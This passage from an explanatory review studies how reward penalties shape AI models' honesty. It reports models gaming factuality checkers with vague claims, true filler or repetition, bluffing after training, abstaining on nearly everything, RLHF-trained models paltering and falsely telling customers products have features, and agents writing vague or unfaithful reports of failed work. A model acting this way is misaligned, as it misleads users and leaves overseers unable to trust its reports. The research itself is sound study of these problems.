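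Bottman and Oblomkov cite another parallel, from *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), that is weaker than it looks. An 8-billion-parameter model called 51.5% of true mathematical statements false after training, up from 38.5%. But before training it often ran out of space without reaching a verdict. The published scores imply that it gave a verdict on only about 60% of the true statements and called about 65% of those false. After training it nearly always gave a verdict, so a smaller share of its verdicts on true statements were wrong.

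### Generous, then cut

The race and the dip both do the most damage early in training, when attempts are least reliable. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a generous reward for attempts, at a ratio well above 1, and cutting it once the model has improved. By their rule, the cut is safe if the trained model's success rate keeps the new ratio above 1.

They tried this on the two-level puzzles by training for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised the success rate from 77% to 87%. They then cut r to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95 but gave the improved model 1.06, and the improved model's honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps. When they used the lottery in the generous phase instead, the success rate did not rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

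On the three-level puzzles, the generous phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only answers with a valid proof or list. It raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. In three runs that then continued at the lower reward, honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. In three runs that started at the lower reward, it ended at 20–47%. The comparison somewhat favours the schedule, because the models that went through the generous phase also had more training in total.

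The researchers did not test the schedule on code, where it would be harder to use. Training cannot reward only proven answers when the answer "correct" has no proof, and a ratio of 3 is above the ceiling for both code models. A generous phase would need a ratio between 1 and about 2.2, a range where most of the code runs dipped first.

Arora and colleagues changed what training maximizes instead of the size of the reward. Their objective is a weighted sum of the logarithms of two probabilities, the chance of success and the chance of avoiding an error. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt answers even when it rarely succeeds. Compared with ordinary training, their most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while right answers fell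 by only 3.1 percentage points.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that labels every puzzle derivable may have lost the ability to distinguish derivable puzzles from the rest, or it may still distinguish them internally but not in its answers. To test which, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple formula that classifies a puzzle from the numbers a model computes while processing it. They fitted the probe to the two-level model before reward training, when the probe was 99% accurate, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

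Given a random derivable puzzle and a random underivable one, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time, so the collapsed models still represented the difference. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had all moved toward "derivable". With its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55–98% of these puzzles derivable, much as the models did.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapse is bluffing. The probe partly supports this by showing that the models could still tell the puzzles apart. But it doesn't establish that the models believed their answers were false, which lying requires, because a learned bias toward "derivable" could produce the same shift in scores.

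### Adding a penalty for failed attempts

In the code and logic tasks, a failed attempt earned nothing. Suppose that it lost λ points instead, as a false claim does under a harsh penalty. An attempt would then earn pr − (1 − p)λ on average, and the model should stay honest if:

(pr − (1 − p)λ)/b > 1

This is an inference from Bottman and Oblomkov's rule, and they did not test it on either task. With p = 0.77, r = 1 and b = 0.5, it gives the following:

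| λ | Ratio | Success rate needed for attempts to pay more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 80% |
| 5 | −0.76 | 92% |

The ratio drops below 1 when λ passes about 1.17. Any harsher penalty shifts the model toward the answer that nobody can check, even though every "buggy" verdict in the calculation is true. This happens because the penalty falls on true verdicts whose supporting evidence fails, while the false answer "correct" incurs no penalty.

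Collapse would not be certain at λ = 1.5, because attempts might improve in time to prevent it. The success rate would only need to rise from 77% to 80%, and it reached 86–87% on the two-level puzzles. At λ = 5, it would need to reach 92%. However, the penalty would probably make the early dip deeper, because calling a correct function buggy would lose points instead of earning none.

The school mathematics runs are the closest to a test. In those runs, a wrong answer lost λ points and "I don't know" earned 0. Under this rule, the break-even penalty was 2.34. The model kept answering at penalties below that. It also kept answering at 2.9, because its accuracy rose above the 75% needed to break even at that penalty. At 9.4 it abstained on at least 99% of problems, much like the models that collapsed into abstention under Mohamadi and colleagues' harshest penalty.

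How far this applies to a working agent depends partly on when it commits to an answer. The models in the code and logic tasks had learned to state their verdict first and look for evidence afterwards. An agent that tested its counterexample before answering would have a higher p, and the penalty would matter less.

### Larger models and real programs

Bottman and Oblomkov's models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the agents that companies release, and trained for at most 200 steps. The logic puzzles are artificial, and so is rewarding the answer "derivable" without a proof. The buggy functions were short and differed from correct ones in one place. The researchers did each code run only once. They also trained no models with scores divided by the spread within each group, as many developers do, though they calculate that this would have lowered the threshold ratio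 on the two-level puzzles from about 1 to 0.77.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge whether programs written for programming contests were correct. The model could run code before giving its verdict. When they rewarded it only for the right verdict, it learned to guess. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, rejecting everything was usually right, and the model went from using its tools 4.9 times per program to less than once. They then gave only 0.05 points for a correct rejection alone, and up to 1 point for one with a working counterexample. Accepting a correct program also earned 1 point, but the grader ran the official tests first, so the model could not earn this reward by accepting a program that failed them. In the final version, the model's counterexamples broke 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6% before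 training.

Deng and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.5 points for accepting a faulty program. This penalty, the reverse of one for failed counterexamples, pushed the model toward rejecting programs instead. On the harder half of their benchmark (630 programs), the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. Those percentages imply that the model accepted 15 fewer faulty programs and rejected 29 more correct ones. The researchers left the penalty out of their final model.

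## Training models to write accurate long answers

Unlike a model that reviews a program and gives a single verdict, a model that writes a biography makes 20 or 30 claims and chooses how many to make and how specific to be. If the reward penalizes errors, the model can omit risky claims or make them vaguer, which it could not do under the three-way rewards for short answers.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

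*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a widely used way to grade long answers. A language model lists the claims in the answer, sentence by sentence. A program then uses each claim as a Google search query and collects up to ten results. Another model decides whether the results support every part of the claim.

Suppose a checker finds support for all 3 claims in one answer and for 18 of the 20 claims in another. Precision, the share of claims with support, is 100% for the short answer and 90% for the long one, although the long one gives the reader six times as many supported facts. A model trained on precision alone could improve its score by cutting the long answer down to 3 supported claims.

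VeriScore therefore combines precision with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, up to a maximum of 1. K is the median number of claims that models make on questions of that type. If K is 20, the short answer has a recall of 0.15 and the long one 0.9. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.26 for the short answer and 0.90 for the long one. The score depends heavily on K. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of biographies and found that raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the average score from 0.44 to 0.33.

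Precision also does not detect important omissions. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested a version of precision that gives more weight to the claims that matter most to the question. Removing key information from answers left this weighted precision at about 83%, while a matching measure of recall fell from 41% to 30%.

A claim without support isn't necessarily false. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. The automatic checker, VeriScore, also makes mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims, and where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It must therefore reject far more than 3% of the claims it should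 accept. In the payoff model, a false-alarm rate of just 3% was enough to make vagueness attractive under a severe penalty.

### Sentences the checker skips

VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. Earlier checkers extracted almost everything, including "All My Sons has key themes", so they could penalize a model for a sentence nobody would want to check. VeriScore found about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

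This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but as a reward it would leave some vague sentences unpenalized. "She was an influential figure in the cultural life of her city" probably contains nothing for VeriScore to extract, so it would change neither the number of supported claims nor the total. A vague sentence escapes the penalty only if VeriScore finds no claim in it at all. One answer said that a systematic review on nicotine had appeared in a particular journal in 2019, without identifying the review. VeriScore extracted that claim, and people judged it too general to verify, which counts as unsupported.

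Under a reward for precision, the value of being vague depends on the rest of the answer. If 18 of 20 claims are supported, another claim raises expected precision only if the checker is more than 90% likely to mark it as supported. A quiz would need a penalty λ of 9 to set the same threshold. If only 45% of the claims are supported, the equivalent λ is about 0.8. Rewarding precision therefore acts like a penalty that increases as the model becomes more accurate.

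### When one unsupported claim loses everything

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule. An answer earned 1 point if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, and it lost up to 0.2 points if it contained little information. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims earns the point 77% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims earns it 36% of the time. The deduction is too small to offset the longer answer's lower chance of earning the point.

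This is the kind of flat penalty that Stigler objected to, because an answer with ten unsupported claims loses no more than an answer with one. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two ways. One scored only the answer, and the other also scored a summary of the model's reasoning. They tested it on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs. Their claim counts and accuracy rates imply the following averages per answer:

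| Test | Training | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | None | 16.6 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Biographies | Answer scored | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Biographies | Answer and summary scored | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | None | 22.6 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact | Answer scored | 11.2 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| LongFact | Answer and summary scored | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

On the biographies, whose subjects the model knew little about, the training mostly removed unsupported claims. The version that scored the summary also added one supported claim per answer. On LongFact, where 90% of the claims were supported before training, the same version removed about 2 unsupported claims per answer but also 6 supported ones.

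The trained model also refused about 30% of the requests for biographies. Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as fully correct, so refusals could explain much of the rise in fully correct biographies from 5% to 44%.

### Rewards for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to stop models from gaining by saying less. Their reward for an answer with S supported claims out of T is:

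S/(T + 1) + w₁ × log(1 + S) + w₂ × J

The first term is approximately precision. The second rewards detail, with each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. J is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one the model gave before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of detail and relevance, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. The answer with 3 supported claims out of 3 now scores 0.75, and the one with 18 out of 20 scores 0.86. A short answer without errors would need at least 7 claims to beat the long one.

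Chen and colleagues added the relevance term because a model can be accurate and detailed about the wrong subject. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

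| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (w₁ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (w₁ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (w₁ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

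Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator. The model made more supported claims than before, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original answers. When detail was also rewarded, precision rose further and the win rate against the original answers fell to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with general facts. But the weight on detail was so small that going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the difference between these two models may be chance.

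The model trained for precision and relevance won 54.4% of comparisons. Its precision was 23.1 points above the original model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. Chen and colleagues chose it as their main model, so their final reward has no separate term for detail. They did not have people check the answers, and GPT-4o's preference is only a rough guide to whether an answer has become vaguer.

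*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from another group, reports that the same approach raised the F1 score of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0 on five benchmarks. The score of Qwen3-14B rose by only 1.7 points, and the scores of two smaller Qwen models fell slightly. The gain on Llama seems real but may not carry over to other models.

Luo and colleagues' method teaches a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it writes the answer. For the training examples, GPT-5 rewrote answers to remove or tone down content from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 68% to 80%. Removing false claims makes an answer more accurate, but toning them down could also raise the score by making them too vague to extract. Luo and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

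### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues', and applied each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the results on biographies, other requests for factual information and two sets of short questions. No method scored significantly higher than the original model on any of the four. These are the averages for 490 biographies:

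| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Two differences became significant once Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims. FAITH gained precision by writing almost nothing. Chen and colleagues' method raised the F1 score for biographies by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when K went from 20 to 23.

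FAITH estimates whether a model knows the answer to a question, adds that estimate to the prompt and rewards the model accordingly. In the reproduction, it cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The reward probably didn't cause this, because the answers had already shrunk to 3 words in an earlier stage of training, when the model copied short quiz answers. On the other factual requests, FAITH's precision was 10% when Amatya and colleagues counted answers with no claims as zero and 78% when they left those answers out. A developer who looked only at precision could rank this model first or last, depending on which scoring method they used.

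KnowRL trains models on short questions, giving 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining earns more on average when the model is less than two-thirds likely to be right, as it would with λ at 2. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model ended up declining 97–100% of questions. Each of these runs used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's, skipped the supervised training that should come first, or did both. When they followed the paper on both points, the model declined about 0.2% of the time. The reward for declining was the same in all these runs, so the size of a penalty alone doesn't determine whether a model ends up declining nearly everything.

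The released KnowRL model declined 93% of 500 short questions in the reproduction, up from 10% before training, and answered two correctly, down from nine. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain, because that figure leaves out the questions it declined.

These results do not show that the original methods failed, because Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once, mostly for less time than its developers had. They ran Chen and colleagues' method for only 11% of the published number of steps and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Luo and colleagues' larger gain on the same Llama model suggests that the shorter training explains part of the shortfall.

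When Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with FactAlign, its average answer shrank from 705 words to 593, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. A drift toward vague language should have lowered that number, so the result is some evidence against such a drift. However, FactAlign's reward counts up to 100 supported claims, so training favors answers with more claims, and the checker may count the same fact twice if the model words it differently.

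### True claims about something else

Amatya and colleagues define filler as supported claims that do not address the question. They asked the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by an explanation that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. It came from a run without the relevance term, but including the term would have changed little, because at Chen and colleagues' weight a relevant answer gains at most 0.1.

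A model can avoid a penalty for false claims by adding filler, as well as by being vague or leaving claims out. Filler is harder to catch with a fact-checker than vagueness or silence, because every sentence is specific and true. The Suarez answer honestly admitted ignorance, but it was rewarded for the filler around that admission.

The reward may not have created the habit of writing filler. Among the methods that produced long answers, the share of biographies containing filler ranged from 36% to 46%, and Chen and colleagues' method was at the bottom of that range. However, the study shows that their reward rises with the number of filler claims, so longer training could encourage more of them. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on the other requests. These drops are probably overestimates, because the human labellers agreed with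 only 55% of the decisions to mark a claim as irrelevant.

A model can also raise its precision by repeating the obvious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn perfect precision by stating ten times that he is a human. They found that models trained to write this way could exceed 80% precision without providing any substantial knowledge. They propose discarding duplicate claims and giving more weight to informative ones before checking them. This would remove the repetition but not necessarily the facts about soil, which are neither duplicates nor true of every person.

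### A penalty for hedging

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) directly penalizes hedging in an image-captioning model. A judging model receives the image, the trained model's caption and a reference caption. It lists the differences between the captions, checks each against the image and rates any error as minor, medium or major. False claims usually count as major errors, omissions as medium and matters of style as minor.

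The reward is therefore a graded penalty, and the researchers varied how steeply it rose. They counted errors on 160 images that people had described in detail:

| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With the steepest weights, the model made 0.86 fewer false claims per caption and left out 0.43 more facts than with equal weights. Part of the improvement in accuracy came with more omissions, which were now penalized less relative to false claims. The effect was stronger when the judge gave each caption a mark out of ten. Captions then became much shorter and omitted more facts, while their marks rose quickly.

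The judge can detect omissions because it has the image. A grader of text rarely has such a complete reference, but *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, which could be used to detect omissions in text.

Captions can also avoid false claims by hedging, as in "the car is red or orange". The judge's instructions treat this as an error if the image clearly shows the colour. As a further safeguard, a program searches each caption for words and phrases such as "possibly", "might be", "roughly" and "hard to tell", along with alternatives such as "A or B". It allows one for every 90 words and reduces the reward for the rest:

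reward × e^(−0.1 × number of hedges over the allowance)

Each hedge beyond the allowance cuts the reward by about 10%. A 200-word caption is allowed two hedges, so one with five keeps 74% of its reward.

Without the hedging penalty, the trained model used 1.75 hedges per 100 words. With it, the rate was 0.89, just below the allowance of about 1.1. Halving the hedges had little effect on accuracy or completeness, as false claims went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. On a separate set of 3,000 images, the penalty made captions slightly worse. They averaged 0.68 more errors than the reference captions, compared with 0.52 more without the penalty. The paper gives no hedging rate from before the reward training, so these results don't show whether the reward caused the hedging that the penalty reduced.

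A list of phrases is a crude test of vagueness. "A vehicle" is vague if the image plainly shows a red delivery van, but it contains no hedge, so only the judge could penalize it. The program also counts justified and unjustified hedges alike. If the light makes several colours in a photograph uncertain, a caption that hedges each one will exceed its allowance and lose reward even though it is accurate.

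## What released models do when errors cost them

A developer who uses another company's model cannot change the reward it was trained on, but can write a penalty into the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether this makes models more careful, using 11 models released between May 2024 and July 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Kimi K2. All 11 are well behind the best models of late 2026.

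### Penalties written into the prompt

The prompts offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", with an instruction to maximize the expected score. A wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, depending on the version. A control prompt allowed "I don't know" but didn't mention points. The questions came from three existing tests, covering school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science.

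No model abstained on the medical questions in about 70,000 answers. The most accurate model got 6% of the questions wrong, so with a penalty of 25 it averaged −0.56 points per question and would have scored higher by declining every question. Models also almost never abstained on school mathematics questions, and wrong answers were about as common at a penalty of 100 as at a penalty of 1.

The graduate science questions were harder, and on these some models did abstain more often when wrong answers were penalized. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them under the control prompt and 20.8% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek's V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model has a more than 99% chance of being right. No model got more than about 74% of these questions right, so even GPT-4o was answering far too often.

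How a model responds to a penalty in its prompt therefore poorly predicts how training with one would affect it. Training with a penalty changes the model, whereas a penalty in the prompt is only an instruction, and the model's response depends on what earlier training rewarded. One small model stopped answering entirely when trained with a penalty of 20, while a stated penalty of 100 hardly affected most of these larger models.

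The models sometimes considered the penalty in their reasoning but answered anyway. DeepSeek's V3 noted that a question about two salaries was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest answer, and then answered $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as a wrong answer given despite doubts, but the answer key may be wrong. The question says that Adrien earned $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, and that his salary then rose by 40%. If hers rose by the same percentage, their new total is exactly $99,076.92. With a penalty of 25, a model that solved every problem would average less than zero if the key were wrong 4% of the time.

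DeepSeek-R1 did abstain on a question about kittens, citing the risk of losing 25 points. The problem only required adding 7, 21 and 12.

### How often models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a larger test of the same choice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

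The test's main score, its index, is:

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions earn 0, so this is the three-way reward with λ at 1. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, rather than how often it is wrong overall.

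Artificial Analysis reports the latest figures for GPT-6.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), those for Google's two models in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
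| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort. Google had at first offered Carbon and Argon only to selected users.

These models abstain far more than the 11 older ones did, but the questions were also different. Some models already abstained often on the original test in 2025, when one declined 58% of the questions. Models may be better at detecting when they can't recall a date than when they have made a mistake in a calculation.

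A model that guesses less can also get fewer questions right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the index and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Together with their guessing rates, these scores imply that Claude got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 10 points per wrong answer, Carbon would still average about 0.13 points per question and Claude would average −1.1.

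A model can guess less without getting fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but the firm changed the questions in October, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that this progress has reversed. None of these figures shows how the companies achieved their rates or whether they penalized wrong answers in training.

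### What the score rewards

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. That would raise the scores of models that answer, but always declining would still score 0. By October 2026 the leading model scored 54, so a model that always declined would no longer have scored close to the best.

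The guessing rate also enters the firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding guesses for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When a model replaces an abstention with a right answer, its accuracy rises, but so does its guessing rate, because the same number of wrong answers is divided by a smaller number of questions it didn't get right. For a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results, an extra wrong answer lowers the index score about five times as much as an extra right answer raises it. For one with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, the ratio is only about 1.4. The effective penalty for a company that trained for this ranking would therefore depend on how its model already performed.

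The test gives little reward for vagueness. If the exact answer is 24.8, then "25" counts as partially correct and scores 0, the same as an abstention. A hedged guess also scores 0. In one example from the grader's instructions, an admission of ignorance is followed by two possible names, one of them right, and the grader must count this as no attempt. In the payoff model, this makes the reward for vagueness, *v*, equal to the reward for silence.

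But a model can still avoid the penalty by being vague. Partial answers count in the denominator of the guessing rate but not in the numerator, so a model that replaced doubtful exact figures with safely rounded ones would appear to guess less. The test asks for "JUST the answer", which leaves little room for vagueness, but a model giving advice in full sentences has much more room to be vague.

### Vague language learned from ratings

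Models can also learn to use vague language even when errors aren't penalised. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model based on ratings of its answers. The training aimed at immediate user satisfaction, so it favoured answers that pleased evaluators, accurate or not.

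The researchers looked for four kinds of language:

- Empty rhetoric sounds persuasive but adds nothing, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Weasel words avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Paltering uses true statements to mislead, such as describing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- Unverified claims assert something without evidence.

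Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each answer contained them. Liang and colleagues compared its judgments with people's in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. The participants agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. o3-mini matched the majority in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of participants agreed. It therefore seems reliable on clear examples, but many examples are ambiguous.

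All four kinds became more common after training, on all three sets of scenarios:

| Kind of language | Shopping advice | Other assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

In one shopping scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. The model's information didn't specify the screen type for two of the three televisions. Before training, the model told the customer this. After training, it said these two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which suggests an OLED screen without claiming that either has one.

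Harsh penalties did not cause this drift toward uncheckable language, so a developer who sees vague reports from an agent can't assume that the penalty λ is too high. The agent may have learned to be vague earlier, from evaluators who liked how it sounded.

Plainly false claims increased as well. Liang and colleagues varied what the model knew about a feature the customer wanted, then recorded what it said. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

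| What the model knew | What it said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product lacks the feature | Has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Product lacks the feature | Unknown | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| Product lacks the feature | Lacks it | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| No information | Has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| No information | Unknown | 62.3% | 9.7% |

When the product lacked the feature, the model became less likely to tell the truth or to evade by saying it didn't know. The payoff model predicts this when false claims carry no penalty, because a lie that pleases the customer then has a higher payoff than an evasion. A penalty for false claims would probably have reduced the lies, but the experiment cannot show whether truth or vagueness would have replaced them.

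Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of language harmed customers' decisions. After training, paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) did the most harm, and its estimated effect had nearly doubled. Unverified claims came next, while weasel words and empty rhetoric had no clear effect. A grader that penalized only false statements would therefore often miss the most harmful answers.

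The increases under RLHF come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but Liang and colleagues also tested larger released models without further training. When they told each model to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions of political opinion, the share of answers containing weasel words ranged from 36% to 83% across models. Some of these words may be justified, since "some people argue" can be an accurate description of a political dispute.

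### Benchmarks that count evasion as honesty

A benchmark can also hide a shift from lying to evasion. MASK, an honesty benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as speaking for a company with a secret to protect. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the belief the model expressed earlier. This separates lies from errors, which an accuracy test cannot do.

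But an answer that takes no side isn't a lie under this definition, and MASK's usual score is the share of answers that are not lies. Suppose one model tells the truth in 60 of 100 cases, evades in 20 and lies in 20. Another tells the truth in 10, evades in 85 and lies in 5. The first scores 80% and the second 95%, although the second takes a side in only 15 cases.

A benchmark of lying can defensibly not count evasion as a lie, since a model that declines to reveal a company's secret has not lied and may have good reason to decline. But a developer can't tell from the score alone whether a harsher penalty made a model more truthful or only more evasive. That requires separate figures for the shares of truthful, evasive and false answers.

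Liang and colleagues also use a measure called the Bullshit Index, which equals 1 minus the strength of the correlation between how likely a model thinks a statement is to be true and whether it claims the statement is true. A high value means the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. The index rose by about 0.29 after training on ratings. It has a related gap, because it compares beliefs with explicit claims that something is true or false and isn't designed to measure how often a model avoids making such a claim.

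### Agents' accounts of their own work

Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of coding agents' reports, which remains the most direct measurement of how agents describe their work. Most tests of agents grade the work itself. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, an agent must submit a brief summary of its work along with its finished files. But Artificial Analysis, in its published instructions, tells graders to use only evidence from the submitted files. An agent would then get the same score whether it gave a false summary or an honest account of what went wrong.

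The same graders can't open the sources that a file cites. They are told to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", and not to fail one just because they can't check it. An invented citation could pass if it looked right, much like the deniable lies in the card game.

Other tests penalize false claims in the work more severely. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, checks the agent's documents against the source material and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. The penalty is flat, but an agent cannot pass simply by leaving things out, because the work must also meet every item on a checklist. MLCR-AA, a test on medical records, passes an answer only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. Both tests therefore penalize omissions, but only of matters they were designed to check.

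GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a test of answers to questions about code. Artificial Analysis found that the newer model was more likely to leave out key facts. The firm doesn't identify the cause, so the drop is not evidence that a penalty made the model say less.

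## Designing penalties for an agent's reports

A developer who trains an agent can set the reward for every kind of report, not only the penalty for false ones. In the payoff model, with a detection rate d of 0.5 and a penalty λ of 5, an agent that knows the login test failed writes a vague report because it earns more (v = 0.4) than an admission (a = 0.3). The table shows two ways of changing the rewards and how each affects another agent that is 90% sure its fix works.

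| | λ = 5, v = 0.4, a = 0.3 | λ = 20, v = 0.4, a = 0.3 | λ = 5, v = 0.1, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the test failed: claims success | −2.00 | −9.50 | −2.00 |
| Knows the test failed: is vague | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Knows the test failed: admits it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 90% sure the fix works: says it works | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| 90% sure the fix works: is vague | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

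Raising λ to 20 only makes the unsure agent vague too. If the developer instead leaves λ at 5, lowers v to 0.1 and raises a to 0.5, the agent that knows about the failure admits it and the unsure one keeps its precise claim.

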